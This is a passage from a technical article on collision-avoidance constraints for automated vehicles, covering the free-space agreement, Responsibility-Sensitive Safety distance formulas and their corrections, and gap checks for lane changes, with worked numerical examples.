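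*An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) describes another approach, which checks each robot's outline at the midpoint between two places. This would catch two side-by-side cars swapping lanes, even without a swap rule, since both would be on the lane marking at the midpoint. It would also catch a follower that goes from 10 metres behind its leader to 10 metres ahead, because the cars would be level at the midpoint. But if the follower ended up 30 metres ahead, it would already be 10 metres ahead at the midpoint, and the check would miss the collision.

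### The free-space agreement

Fabiani and Grammatico's 2018 remedy is a limit on relative speed, which they call a free-space agreement. The free space between a leader and a follower is the part of their separation that exceeds the minimum, d − d^s. In one step, the follower may gain at most half of it on the leader:

Δt · (follower's speed − leader's speed) ≤ (d − d^s) / 2

The next separation is the present one minus the distance gained, so it is at least

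d − (d − d^s) / 2 = (d + d^s) / 2

Since d is at least d^s, this average is also at least d^s. The follower therefore stays at least the minimum separation behind the leader, so a jump is impossible.

For example, take d = 40 metres, d^s = 20 metres and a step of three seconds. The free space is 20 metres, so the follower may gain 10 metres, which limits its closing speed to 3.3 metres per second. The separation after the step is at least 30 metres. If the follower always closes as fast as the agreement permits, the free space halves with every step.

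| Time | Separation | Free space | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 20 m | 3.3 m/s |
| 3 s | 30 m | 10 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 6 s | 25 m | 5 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 9 s | 22.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.4 m/s |

Limiting a follower to half the free space in each step is more cautious than the purpose requires. If it used all 20 metres in the first step, it would still be behind its leader, at the minimum separation. Under the agreement, the total distance it uses approaches 20 metres but never reaches it.

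The first safety proposition is that the gap rule and the agreement together guarantee longitudinal safety, meaning that two vehicles in the same lane are at least the minimum separation apart at every sampled moment and keep their order while they stay in that lane. The proof uses one constant minimum separation for all vehicles. In the model, however, the minimum separation d^s grows with speed, so the average of d and the old d^s may fall short of the new d^s. The vehicles still keep their order because the average is positive, and the gap rule separately enforces the new minimum.

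The agreement also restricts the leader, because it limits the difference between the two speeds. In the example, if the follower plans to drive at 30 metres per second, the leader may not plan to drive below 26.7 metres per second. At the minimum separation there is no free space, so the leader may not plan to drive slower than the follower.

In the journal version's simulations, the braking limit averages 1.39 metres per second squared, which lets a car slow by about 4.2 metres per second in one step. If a leader and follower start at the same speed and the follower keeps its speed, the leader can brake at this limit for the whole step only if the free space is at least 25 metres. With less space, the follower's plan must first be revised to a lower speed. When the vehicles revise their plans in turn, a leader may therefore have to wait to slow down until the follower's plan changes, even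 if slowing down doesn't improve the follower's own objective.

The journal version replaces the agreement with a weaker rule: a vehicle must stay ahead of or behind another, as it is now, if the two share a lane both now and at the next moment. Together with the gap rule, this lets a follower use all the free space. In the example, the highest closing speed doubles to 6.7 metres per second.

The new rule also lets a car close quickly on its leader during the step in which it pulls out to overtake. Suppose a follower is 20 metres behind its leader, closes at 10 metres per second and changes lanes during a three-second step. It ends the step in the other lane, 10 metres ahead, so the journal version permits the plan. On the road, however, the follower reaches its leader's rear bumper after 1.55 seconds. In a five-second lane change like the one described earlier, it would by then have moved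 only about 0.8 of the 1.8 metres sideways that it needs to get past. The 2018 agreement would have prevented this crash because it applies to any two cars that share a lane at the start of the step. With no free space between them, the follower could not have closed at all.

### A lane change is longer than a step

Shorter steps do not prevent the overtaking car's collision. With steps of 0.3 seconds, the plan puts the follower in the next lane after one step, 17 metres behind its old leader. The gap rule then stops applying to the pair, and the follower may keep closing at 10 metres per second. It still hits the leader's rear corner, more than a second after the plan has placed it in the next lane.

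The two rules miss some collisions because the plan records a vehicle's lane as a whole number, which leaves out the crossing between lanes. Mattas and colleagues identified 692 lane changes, some manual and some automated, by six vehicles with the latest driver-assistance systems. Five of the vehicles could change lanes automatically on the stretch of road studied. The quickest system took around five seconds to change lanes, and its designers seem to have made it quick so that the surrounding traffic has less time to change.

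Lane labels taken from real traffic have the same limitation. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) extracted 7,636 lane changes from recordings made by Waymo's automated cars. They assigned each vehicle to the nearest lane centre, so its label changed at one instant, when it was about halfway across. To describe the whole manoeuvre, they also had to find its start and end from the vehicle's changing distance to the lane centres.

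UN Regulation No. 79, which covers type approval of steering systems, defines the crossing by the wheels. Under an amendment reproduced by MarkLines, a lane-change manoeuvre starts when a front tyre touches the lane marking, and its end is determined by the position of the rear wheels. In the five-second lane change assumed above, part of the car is in each lane for about 1.7 seconds, or nearly six steps of 0.3 seconds. In an eight-second lane change, the car would straddle the marking for 2.7 seconds. During this time, the car blocks two lanes, but the gap rule protects it in only one.

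A planner could treat a car that is changing lanes as present in both lanes for several steps. In the graph method of Käfer and colleagues, this is easy for the other vehicles, whose plans are fixed lists, so the planner would remove the road around a crossing vehicle from both lanes. It is harder for the ego vehicle, because the graph would need more vertices to record how far across the car is, and the gap rule would have to apply in both lanes until the car had finished crossing. The planner would also find fewer opportunities to change lanes, because both lanes would need room at the same time.

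The two rules are not sufficient with either time step. Three-second steps are closer to the length of a real lane change, but they make it easy for a follower to jump past its leader. With 0.3-second steps, such a jump requires an unrealistic speed, but the plan completes a lane change before a real car would have moved noticeably sideways.

### What the propositions guarantee

For vehicles that share their plans, the arguments of Fabiani and Grammatico establish three things about the planned motion:

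- At every sampled moment, two vehicles in the same lane are at least the minimum separation apart.
- Two vehicles that share a lane at two successive moments are in the same order at both.
- No two vehicles within the side-by-side distance of each other trade lanes in one step.

In the model, the separation between two vehicles changes at a constant rate within a step. If the vehicles stay in the same lane and the minimum separation is constant, they therefore also keep that minimum between two moments. In the version with only the gap rule and the swap rule, the first and third results still hold, and the second holds as long as no closing speed reaches 2d^s / Δt.

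The guarantee assumes that the cars start with feasible positions and speeds. Because the position equation uses the speed at the start of each step, the initial positions and speeds determine the separation at the end of the first step, whatever the planner decides. If two cars in one lane are 40 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second, they will be 10 metres apart after a three-second step. With a minimum separation of 20 metres, no feasible plan keeps them in the same lane. The propositions also assume that the planner finds a feasible plan each time it replans, which busy traffic can prevent.

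The vehicles must carry out the plans they have shared and move as the model predicts. Over a three-second step, a real car that accelerates steadily at 1.39 metres per second squared travels 6.3 metres farther than the position equation gives, and a leader that brakes at the same rate travels 6.3 metres less. If both happen in the same step, the real separation is 12.5 metres shorter than planned. With a 0.3-second step, the difference is about 13 centimetres. The minimum separation has to be large enough to cover this error.

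The minimum separation also has to exceed the length of the vehicles if the planner measures positions at the front. With a 10-metre minimum, a car whose front is 10 metres behind the front of a 16.5-metre lorry satisfies the rule, even though the car's front is 6.5 metres inside the trailer.

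## How large must the gap behind another vehicle be?

The minimum separation must cover a vehicle's length, the errors of the motion model, and the room a follower needs to react and stop if its leader brakes unexpectedly, for example because of a fallen load. The safe distance is the smallest bumper-to-bumper gap from which the follower can still avoid a collision, under stated assumptions about reactions and brakes.

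### The worst case, step by step

The calculation uses six quantities:

- v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader when the leader starts to brake.
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the follower reacts.
- A is the follower's highest possible acceleration during that delay.
- b is the braking rate that the follower is sure to reach.
- B is the hardest braking to expect from the leader.

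A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2b). In the worst case, the leader brakes at B just as the follower is accelerating:

1. During the response time, the follower covers ρv + Aρ²/2 and reaches the speed v + ρA.
2. It then brakes at b and covers another (v + ρA)²/(2b) before it stops.
3. The leader covers u²/(2B) before it stops.

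The follower stops short of the leader if the initial gap plus the leader's distance exceeds the follower's distance. The safe distance is therefore

d_safe = ρv + Aρ²/2 + (v + ρA)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative, as it can when the leader is much faster.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this formula as the starting point for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rule set of the driving-technology company Mobileye. The paper's symbols are a_max,accel for A, a_min,brake for b and a_max,brake for B. Under RSS, a follower whose gap falls below the safe distance has ρ seconds to start braking at b or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. On LinkedIn, Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe pointed out a small error in the original derivation, which Braun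 (2018) corrected in *Minimum safe distance*.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot collide before they stop. The RSS proof rules out an earlier collision by assuming that the follower's braking rate, b, is smaller than the leader's, B. Once the follower is as fast as the leader, it stays at least as fast until both have stopped, because it loses speed more slowly. The gap therefore grows only while the follower is slower and cannot grow after that, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

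The formula also covers milder cases, because a leader that brakes more gently than B is farther ahead at every moment than in the worst case, and a follower that brakes harder than b is farther back.

### An example at 30 metres per second

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the follower can accelerate at 2 m/s² and the leader can brake at 8 m/s².

| | Follower sure of 8 m/s² | Follower sure of 4 m/s² |
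|---|---|---|
| Follower's travel during the response time | 15.25 m | 15.25 m |
| Follower's braking distance from 31 m/s | 60.06 m | 120.13 m |
| Leader's braking distance from 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Safe distance | 19.06 m | 79.13 m |

The 60-metre difference comes entirely from the follower's guaranteed braking rate. Its brakes may be as good as the leader's, but if its designers can guarantee only 4 m/s², it has to stay 79 metres behind.

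The safe distance also depends on the response time. Brakes take a moment to build up force, and Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022) count this lag as part of the response time in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*. In one of their examples the lag is 0.4 seconds. Adding that to the half second above raises the safe distance for the follower with the better brakes from 19 to 35 metres, an increase of about four metres for each extra tenth of a second.

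The delay can also vary during a journey. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) studied cars that send some of their computing, such as trajectory planning, to a server by radio. While the server is planning, their system checks the gap using the longer response time. If the gap is too short for that response time but long enough for the on-board computer's response time plus the time needed to switch back, the car keeps using the server and prepares to switch back. If the gap is shorter still, the car switches back and brakes.

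The assumption that the follower accelerates throughout the response time is pessimistic. Without it, the safe distance for the follower with better brakes falls from 19 to 15 metres. Sidorenko and colleagues prove that the gap is still safe if a designer calculates it using any upper limit on the acceleration during the response time instead of the real acceleration. RSS uses the highest limit, A, for the whole response time. A designer who knows that the car's cruise control never accelerates while the gap to the leader is closing can use a lower limit and a shorter gap.

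### The same condition, proved in 2011

Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), had already proved an equivalent condition for two cars, and extended the result to a whole motorway. With x_F for the follower's position, x_L for the leader's, and the other symbols as above, a follower may choose freely between braking and accelerating if

x_F + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) · (Aρ²/2 + ρv) < x_L + u²/(2B)

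This looks different from the RSS formula because the square is already expanded. In the RSS formula, the follower's braking distance is

(v + ρA)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b) · ρv + (A/b) · Aρ²/2

The last two terms are A/b times the distance the follower covers during the response time. The RSS formula also contains that distance itself, so together they make (A/b + 1) · (Aρ²/2 + ρv). The 2011 condition therefore requires x_L − x_F to exceed the RSS safe distance.

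The remaining differences are small. Loos and colleagues treat cars as points and explain that adding a car length to the follower's position corrects for this. They also allow b to equal B, which causes no problem because two cars that brake equally hard keep the same speed difference until one stops.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, wrote the RSS rules in the same kind of logic and used a theorem prover to show that the follower never hits the leader. Their proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true as long as the cars follow the rules. The invariant is that if both cars braked now, the follower at b and the leader at B, the follower would stop behind the leader.

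In the example with the weaker brakes, the invariant requires a gap of 56.25 metres, the difference between the two braking distances from 30 m/s. The safe distance is 79.13 metres because the follower may need half a second to react. If the worst case begins at exactly that gap, the follower is 77.9 metres behind when it starts to brake. By then it has sped up to 31 m/s and the leader has slowed to 26 m/s. The invariant requires exactly 77.9 metres at those speeds, so the follower can still stop in time, with no margin left.

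### Fixed gaps and the two-second rule

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front rather than calculate braking distances. They measure the gap from the moment that car's rear passes a fixed point to the moment their own front does. The table compares this rule with the safe distance when both cars drive at the same speed. The response time and acceleration are the same as before, and the car in front can brake at 8 m/s².

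| Speed of both cars | Safe distance, follower sure of 8 m/s² | Safe distance, follower sure of 4 m/s² | Two-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.6 m | 14.1 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 12.8 m | 40.4 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 19.1 m | 79.1 m | 60 m |
| 40 m/s | 25.3 m | 130.4 m | 80 m |

If both vehicles have equal brakes and equal speeds, their braking distances almost cancel, and the required gap is 0.625 seconds of travel plus 31 centimetres. A gap defined in seconds therefore has the right form, and two seconds is more than enough. Unequal brakes add a term that grows with the square of the speed. For the follower with a guaranteed braking rate of only 4 m/s², this term is v²/16, and a two-second gap is too short above about 20 m/s (71 km/h).

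A fixed gap suits a limited range of speeds. Twenty metres is enough for the follower with stronger guaranteed braking up to about 31 m/s, but it is three times what that follower needs at 10 m/s. For the follower with weaker guaranteed braking, it is enough only up to about 13 m/s.

Very short fixed gaps depend on fast reactions and well-matched brakes. At 30 m/s, the 6.5 metres between the Buicks in San Diego would allow a response time of about 0.2 seconds, assuming equal brakes and a follower that does not accelerate. If the leader could brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 7.5, the difference in braking distance would use up 3.75 of the 6.5 metres.

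Fixed gaps and time gaps also ignore the leader's speed. If the follower drives at 30 m/s and the leader at 20, the better-braked follower needs 50 metres instead of 19. Behind a stationary queue it needs 75 metres, but the two-second rule provides only 60. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that driver-assistance systems typically use such fixed rules of thumb, which can be too cautious in some conditions and too optimistic in others.

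The RSS formula adapts to speed, but its braking rates depend on the tyres and the road as well as the car. Koopman and colleagues work through the effects of friction, slopes and bends. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, for instance, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 0.5 m/s². The safe distance in the example with the weaker brakes then grows from 79 to 93 metres, because the follower loses a larger share of its braking than the leader does. Conditions that change during braking are harder to allow for, as when the leader stops on dry road and the follower reaches a patch of ice.

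The reasoning behind the RSS formula predates automated driving. Peter Gipps's 1981 car-following model, which traffic simulators use, calculates the highest speed at which a driver with a given gap could still stop behind a braking leader. The RSS formula can also be solved for speed. At 40 metres behind a leader doing 30 m/s, a follower that can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s² may drive at no more than 24.9 m/s.

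However, a model built on stopping distances is not necessarily safe in every state. In *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, Jin (2025) found that Gipps's model gives no well-defined answer when the follower is already closer to the vehicle ahead than the spacing the model requires in standing traffic. Jin also found that adding a braking limit to Newell's simpler model in the obvious way can lead to safety violations.

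### When the follower has the better brakes

A follower with better brakes than its leader needs a shorter gap, and the formula gives one. But if B is smaller than b, the proof no longer applies and the formula can give a gap that is too short.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² but the leader at only 6. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 31 centimetres, yet even a three-metre gap leads to a crash. During the half-second response time, the leader slows to 27 m/s, the follower speeds up to 31 and the gap shrinks to two metres. The follower then brakes harder than the leader, but it is still 4 m/s faster and hits the leader 0.6 seconds later. The formula compares only the positions where the cars would stop, so it puts the follower 2.7 metres behind the leader even though they would collide before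 stopping.

Koopman and colleagues found this flaw through modelling and simulation, after a derivation from stopping distances had confirmed the formula. Their correction adds a second calculation for cases where the follower brakes harder than the leader and is moving faster than the leader at the end of the response time. The required gap is then the larger of the two results.

Sidorenko and colleagues showed that this correction lacks a condition. The cars can touch midway and separate again only if the follower would stop before the leader does. If the leader stops first, the gap shrinks until the follower stops too, and the original formula is correct.

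Their version uses the speeds at the end of the response time, which are v' = v + ρA for the follower and u' = u − ρB for a leader that is still moving. If b is greater than B and v' lies between u' and (b/B) · u', the safe distance is

(v − u)ρ + (A + B)ρ²/2 + (v' − u')²/(2(b − B))

The first two terms give how much the gap shrinks during the response time. The third gives how much more it shrinks while both cars brake, until their speeds are equal. In every other case, the original formula applies.

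The next table shows the effect for two cars at 30 m/s and a follower that can brake at 8 m/s².

| Leader's hardest braking | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 19.1 m | 19.1 m |
| 7 m/s² | 11.0 m | 11.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.3 m | 5.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 0 m | 1.9 m |

At 7 m/s² the leader still stops slightly before the follower, so the correction makes no difference. The missing condition matters more at longer response times. In an example from Sidorenko and colleagues, the leader drives at 18 m/s and the follower at 15 m/s, the follower accelerates at 3 m/s², and the response time is two seconds. The earlier correction requires a gap of 38.2 metres, although 32.2 metres is enough.

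*A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that includes both conditions. For cars that brake immediately, the checker first tests whether the gap exceeds the follower's whole stopping distance, which is always safe. If it does not, the checker compares the cars' stopping points and checks whether they would touch before stopping. Rizaldi and Immler prove that, under their model of steady braking, the checker accepts a situation exactly when the cars do not collide.

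A designer can also keep the original formula and never set B below b. This is safe because a leader that brakes more gently than assumed is always farther ahead than the formula predicts. Behind the leader that can brake at only 6 m/s², the follower then keeps a gap of 19.1 metres instead of 5.0. The larger gap may be acceptable for a single car on a motorway, but it would defeat the purpose of a closely spaced platoon.

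### From the safe distance to the planner's minimum separation

The safe distance runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. If a planner measures positions at the front of each vehicle, the minimum separation is therefore the safe distance plus the leader's length. In the first example, the safe distance is 19.1 metres, so the minimum separation is 23.6 metres behind a 4.5-metre car and 35.6 metres behind a 16.5-metre lorry with the same speed and brakes.

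Käfer and colleagues give each vehicle a fixed distance, d^s, that applies both ahead of it and behind it. But the safe distance depends on both cars' speeds and on which car is in front. With the weaker brakes of the example, a car doing 20 m/s needs 9 metres behind one doing 30 m/s, while a car doing 30 m/s needs 110 metres behind one doing 20 m/s. A fixed distance that is safe in both cases is therefore about 100 metres longer than necessary when the slower car is behind.

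Letting the gap vary with speed would avoid this waste, but the graph method works only if the allowed combinations of position and speed form a convex set. The safe distance may or may not meet this requirement, depending on whether the ego vehicle is the follower or the leader.

Suppose first that the ego vehicle is the follower, at position s with speed v. The leader's plan is fixed, with position p, speed u and length ℓ. The rule is then

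s + ρv + Aρ²/2 + (v + ρA)²/(2b) ≤ p − ℓ + u²/(2B)

The right side is known, and the left side curves upwards as v grows, so the states that satisfy the inequality form a convex set. For example, behind a leader driving at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 9.1 metres at 20 m/s and 174.1 metres at 40 m/s. Halfway between these two states, it drives at 30 m/s with a gap of 91.6 metres, which is more than the 79.1 metres it needs.

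The corrected formula for better brakes keeps this property. At any given moment after the leader brakes, the distance the follower has covered is a convex function of its initial speed. The required gap depends on the largest shortfall over all those moments, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

Fabiani and Grammatico's solver accepts only linear constraints, so it cannot use the squared term. It could instead approximate the curve with straight lines that join neighbouring points on it. These lines lie on or above the curve, so the approximation never shortens the required gap. With b at 4 m/s² and points 5 m/s apart, it lengthens the gap by at most 0.8 metres.

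Now suppose that the ego vehicle is the leader, at position s with speed u and length ℓ, and the follower's plan is fixed at position q and speed v:

s + u²/(2B) ≥ q + ℓ + ρv + Aρ²/2 + (v + ρA)²/(2b)

The term u²/(2B) is the ego vehicle's own braking distance, which counts towards the gap because a faster leader takes longer to stop and so leaves its follower more room. The left side again curves upwards, but it now has to stay above a limit, so the safe states do not form a convex set. For example, if the follower is travelling at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle must be at least 110.4 metres ahead at 20 m/s and 35.4 metres ahead at 40 m/s. A solver that averaged these two safe states would put it 72.9 metres ahead at 30 m/s, about six metres short of the 79.1 metres it needs at that speed.

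The simplest remedy is to assume that the ego vehicle can stop instantly. The rule is then linear and the set convex, but the ego vehicle must keep 135.4 metres ahead of the follower at every speed. Using the ego vehicle's braking distance from the lowest speed it might drive at is also safe and requires a smaller gap. If that speed is 20 m/s, the required gap is 110.4 metres.

A closer approximation replaces the curve u²/(2B) with its tangent, the straight line that touches it at one chosen speed. The tangent never rises above the curve, so the required gap is never too small. It is too large by the square of the difference between the ego vehicle's speed and the chosen speed, divided by 2B. With B at 8 m/s², this excess is 1.6 metres for a difference of 5 m/s and 6.25 metres for 10 m/s. Since the vehicles take turns revising their plans, the planner can take the chosen speed for each time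 step from the ego vehicle's previous plan. The tangent is exact at those speeds, so a previous plan that obeyed the safe-distance rule remains available.

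## When is there room to change lanes?

A car that changes lanes while its neighbours stay in theirs must keep a large enough gap to the leader in its old lane and to both the leader and the follower in the new lane. The gap in the old lane matters until the whole car has left that lane. The two gaps in the new lane matter from the moment the car's side crosses the marking, so all three must be large enough while the car straddles the marking.

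Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, calculate these moments for a simulated articulated lorry. With W for the lane width, w for the vehicle's width and r for a steady sideways speed, they are:

- entry into the new lane: t_enter = (W − w)/(2r)
- exit from the old lane: t_exit = (W + w)/(2r)
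- end of the lane change: t_end = W/r

The lanes are 3.2 metres wide and the lorry moves sideways at 0.8 metres per second, so the lane change takes four seconds. If the lorry is 2.5 metres wide, it starts to enter the new lane after 0.4 seconds and has fully left the old one after 3.6 seconds.

### Four checks for a lorry

A learning program drives this lorry by choosing among actions such as "change lane to the left". Before each choice, a filter removes any lane change that fails one of four gap checks. The required gap comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following model common in traffic simulators:

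s_min(v, Δv) = s_0 + T · v + v · Δv / (2√(a · b))

Here v is the speed of whichever vehicle is behind, Δv is how much faster it is than the one ahead, s_0 is the gap in standing traffic, T is a time gap, a is the highest acceleration and b is a comfortable braking rate. Let the ego vehicle drive at v, and let s_1, s_2 and s_3 be its distances from the old leader, the new leader and the new follower, whose speeds are v_1, v_2 and v_3. The checks are:

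- Old leader, at exit: s_1 − (v − v_1) · t_exit ≥ s_min(v, v − v_1)
- New leader, at entry: s_2 − (v − v_2) · t_enter ≥ s_min(v, v − v_2)
- New leader, at the end: s_2 − (v − v_2) · t_end ≥ s_min(v, v − v_2)
- New follower, at entry: s_3 − (v_3 − v) · t_enter ≥ s_min(v_3, v_3 − v)

Suppose the lorry drives at 22 m/s, with s_0 = 2 metres, T = 1 second, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s².

| Neighbour | Its speed | Distance needed at the start |
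|---|---|---|
| Old leader | 20 m/s | 46.7 m |
| New leader | 23 m/s | 15.8 m |
| New follower | 25 m/s | 54.8 m |

A fixed minimum of 40 metres would be too short for two of these neighbouring vehicles and more than twice what the third requires. The checks improve on this by accounting for speed, closing speed and the time until each gap matters. However, they assume every vehicle holds its speed during the manoeuvre, and they do not account for the new follower once the lorry has entered the lane.

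The printed inequalities also mix two kinds of distance. Pathare and colleagues measure from front bumper to front bumper, but the driver model's gap is the free road between vehicles, and the inequalities don't subtract the vehicle's length. If the lorry is 16.5 metres long and all the vehicles drive at 22 m/s, the last check allows a follower whose front bumper is 24 metres behind the lorry's. That leaves 7.5 metres of free road, which the follower covers in about a third of a second.

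Training without the filter produced fewer collision-free driving policies among those with the best trade-offs between energy and driver costs. The filter evidently helps the program learn, but the result is weak evidence of safety because Pathare and colleagues tested each policy on only five runs of about three kilometres.

### Hard and soft gaps in town

Hasanzadeh, Kargarian and Farasat (2026), in *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic*, avoid the problem with vehicle lengths. They measure positions at the vehicles' centres and add half of each vehicle's length to the required distance. Written for bumper gaps, with g_F ahead and g_R behind in the new lane, the hard constraints are:

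- g_F ≥ d_F
- g_R ≥ d_R
- g_R ≥ d_R + τ · (v_R − v)

The last condition increases the required rear gap by the distance covered in τ seconds at the closing speed when the follower, at speed v_R, is faster than the ego vehicle. The middle condition is still necessary because the added term is negative for a slower follower and would reduce the required gap.

The planner also has larger, preferred gaps, which it may undercut by an amount ε at a cost:

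- g_F + ε_F ≥ D_F + h_F · v
- g_R + ε_R ≥ D_R + h_R · v_R + τ · (v_R − v)

For example, let d_R and D_R be 5 metres, τ be 2 seconds and h_R be 1.5 seconds. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and the follower at 14 m/s, the rear gap must be at least 13 metres and should be 34 metres. The planner can accept a 20-metre gap if the lane change is worth the penalty, but it must reject any gap under 13 metres. With a single fixed gap, the designers would have to choose between blocking useful lane changes in dense traffic and accepting tight ones on an empty road.

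The closing-speed term is linear, which suits the planner's solver, although braking distance grows with the square of the speed difference. With a two-second allowance, a follower that reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² has enough room to slow to the ego vehicle's speed if it is closing at up to 9.6 m/s (35 km/h). That covers most town traffic but not a fast motorway lane.

The rear constraints apply only in the time step when the planner chooses the lane change. After that step, the model places the car entirely in its new lane and checks only the vehicle ahead there. Like the other planners with whole-number lanes, it no longer checks the vehicle ahead in the old lane.

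### What the ego vehicle owes the new follower

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. In *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Zahn and Althoff turn this duty into a test of a planned lane change. For each lane, they calculate a safe free space, which contains every position at least a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind. The vehicle changing lanes must be within the safe free space of each lane it occupies, even partly.

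Suppose the old lane is safe up to 140 metres at one moment, and the new lane is safe from 120 to 180 metres. A car straddling the lane marking then has to be between 120 and 140 metres, even though each lane alone has more room. Both free spaces move and change size as the traffic moves, so the test covers the whole manoeuvre.

Once the ego vehicle is fully in the new lane, the follower in that lane has to keep a safe distance. Until then, Pek and colleagues make the ego vehicle responsible for that distance. They found no regulation on when or how a follower must react to a merging car, so they assume the worst case, in which the follower ignores the ego vehicle until the lane change is complete and accelerates as hard as its engine allows. In their engine model, the available acceleration at higher speeds is inversely proportional to speed.

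If two cars travel at 30 m/s with equal brakes (8 m/s²), a one-second response time and a five-second lane change, a rear gap of 30 metres is enough as long as the follower holds its speed. If the follower accelerates at full power, with the engine figures from Pek and colleagues' evaluation, it gains 14.9 metres on the ego vehicle and reaches 35.8 m/s. The safe distance is then 59.6 metres, so the starting gap must be about 74 metres. Designers can assume milder acceleration by applying a factor between 0 and 1, which can reduce the required starting gap by more than half.

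Human drivers accept far less room than the test requires. Pek and colleagues applied it to 556 recorded lane changes on US Highway 101. About 40 per cent passed with a one-second response time, and about 55 per cent passed with the 0.3 seconds they assume for automated vehicles. The lane changes failed mainly because the new follower was too close at the start or could have closed the gap by accelerating. Drivers presumably count on followers to ease off, and an automated car that never counts on this would often have to wait when most people would change lanes.

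The test also helps determine who is at fault. If the ego vehicle stayed within the free spaces but a collision still happened, Pek and colleagues conclude that another driver broke the rules. This holds only if the formal rules exclude every collision between law-abiding drivers and the ego vehicle has accurate data on where nearby vehicles are and how hard they can brake.

Avoiding blame can conflict with avoiding harm. Suppose the leader brakes steadily to 10 m/s while a follower approaches at 30 m/s, as may happen at the end of a traffic jam. The ego vehicle can protect its front gap by slowing to 10 m/s, but the follower may then hit it at a relative speed of 20 m/s and be at fault. If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s instead, its speed differs from each neighbour's by only 10 m/s, but it may hit the leader. Pek and colleagues would allow it to drive at 20 m/s and think legislators need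 to refine the rules for such cases.

### If another driver misbehaves

The test assumes that the neighbours stay in their lanes. Pek and colleagues give the ego vehicle a set of responses for when they do not:

- A leader or follower changes lanes after the ego vehicle has started. The ego vehicle brakes to regain a safe position within a set time. If it can't, it steers back into its old lane while braking, provided there is room, and otherwise makes an emergency stop.
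- A vehicle from a third lane moves into the free space. The same responses apply, and the ego vehicle may also accelerate so that the intruder ends up behind it. If the intruder is entering the new lane, the ego vehicle can stay in its old lane or return to it. Matching the intruder's sideways movement keeps the two from getting closer in the meantime.
- The new follower accelerates into the gap. The ego vehicle speeds up to preserve the distance and, if that fails, swerves back.

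In a simulation of 100 million random lane changes, about 60 million passed the test. Random misbehaviour made 20 million of these unsafe, nearly three quarters of them because a vehicle came in from a third lane. The ego vehicle avoided a collision every time and needed an emergency stop in only 0.1 per cent of the unsafe cases. The simulated drivers misbehaved only in the ways the responses were designed to handle, so the result shows that the responses work together but not that the list is complete.

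### Sideways distance and cut-ins

Lane numbers are a crude measure of how close two cars are sideways. RSS uses metres. Its lateral safe distance assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time ρ, at up to A_y, and then brake their sideways movement at b_y or harder. If the cars move towards each other at sideways speeds p and q, neither of which is negative, the distance is

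d_lat = μ + ρp + A_yρ²/2 + (p + ρA_y)²/(2b_y) + ρq + A_yρ²/2 + (q + ρA_y)²/(2b_y)

where μ is the margin that must remain at the end. This resembles the longitudinal formula without the term for the leader's braking distance, since neither car is moving out of the other's way.

With ρ = 0.5 seconds, A_y = 0.2 m/s², b_y = 0.8 m/s² and μ = 10 centimetres, two cars holding their lanes need 16 centimetres between their sides. If one moves towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.41 metres. Two 1.8-metre cars centred in 3.5-metre lanes have 1.7 metres between them. In the five-second lane change described earlier, the sideways distance therefore becomes unsafe about 0.3 seconds before the car reaches the marking.

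Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. Cars side by side in adjacent lanes have no longitudinal gap, and a car directly behind another has no lateral gap, but both arrangements are normal. A collision requires overlap in both directions, so the cars can prevent it by keeping either distance safe. The gap rule uses the same logic, but its lateral condition is that the cars are in the same lane.

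The order in which the distances become unsafe determines how each car must respond. Suppose car i is eight metres ahead of car j in the next lane, both drive at 30 m/s, and the longitudinal safe distance is 19 metres. Car i starts to cut in. The danger begins when the lateral distance also becomes too short, so the required response is lateral. Car i must start braking its sideways movement within half a second, and car j must not drift towards car i. Car j doesn't have to brake while car i is still cutting in.

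If vehicle i were 40 metres ahead of vehicle j, it could complete the lane change without creating danger, even though the lateral distance between them would become unsafe. If i then slowed until the lengthwise gap fell below the safe distance, j would have to brake, because the danger would have arisen lengthwise.

### The distances in the UN regulations

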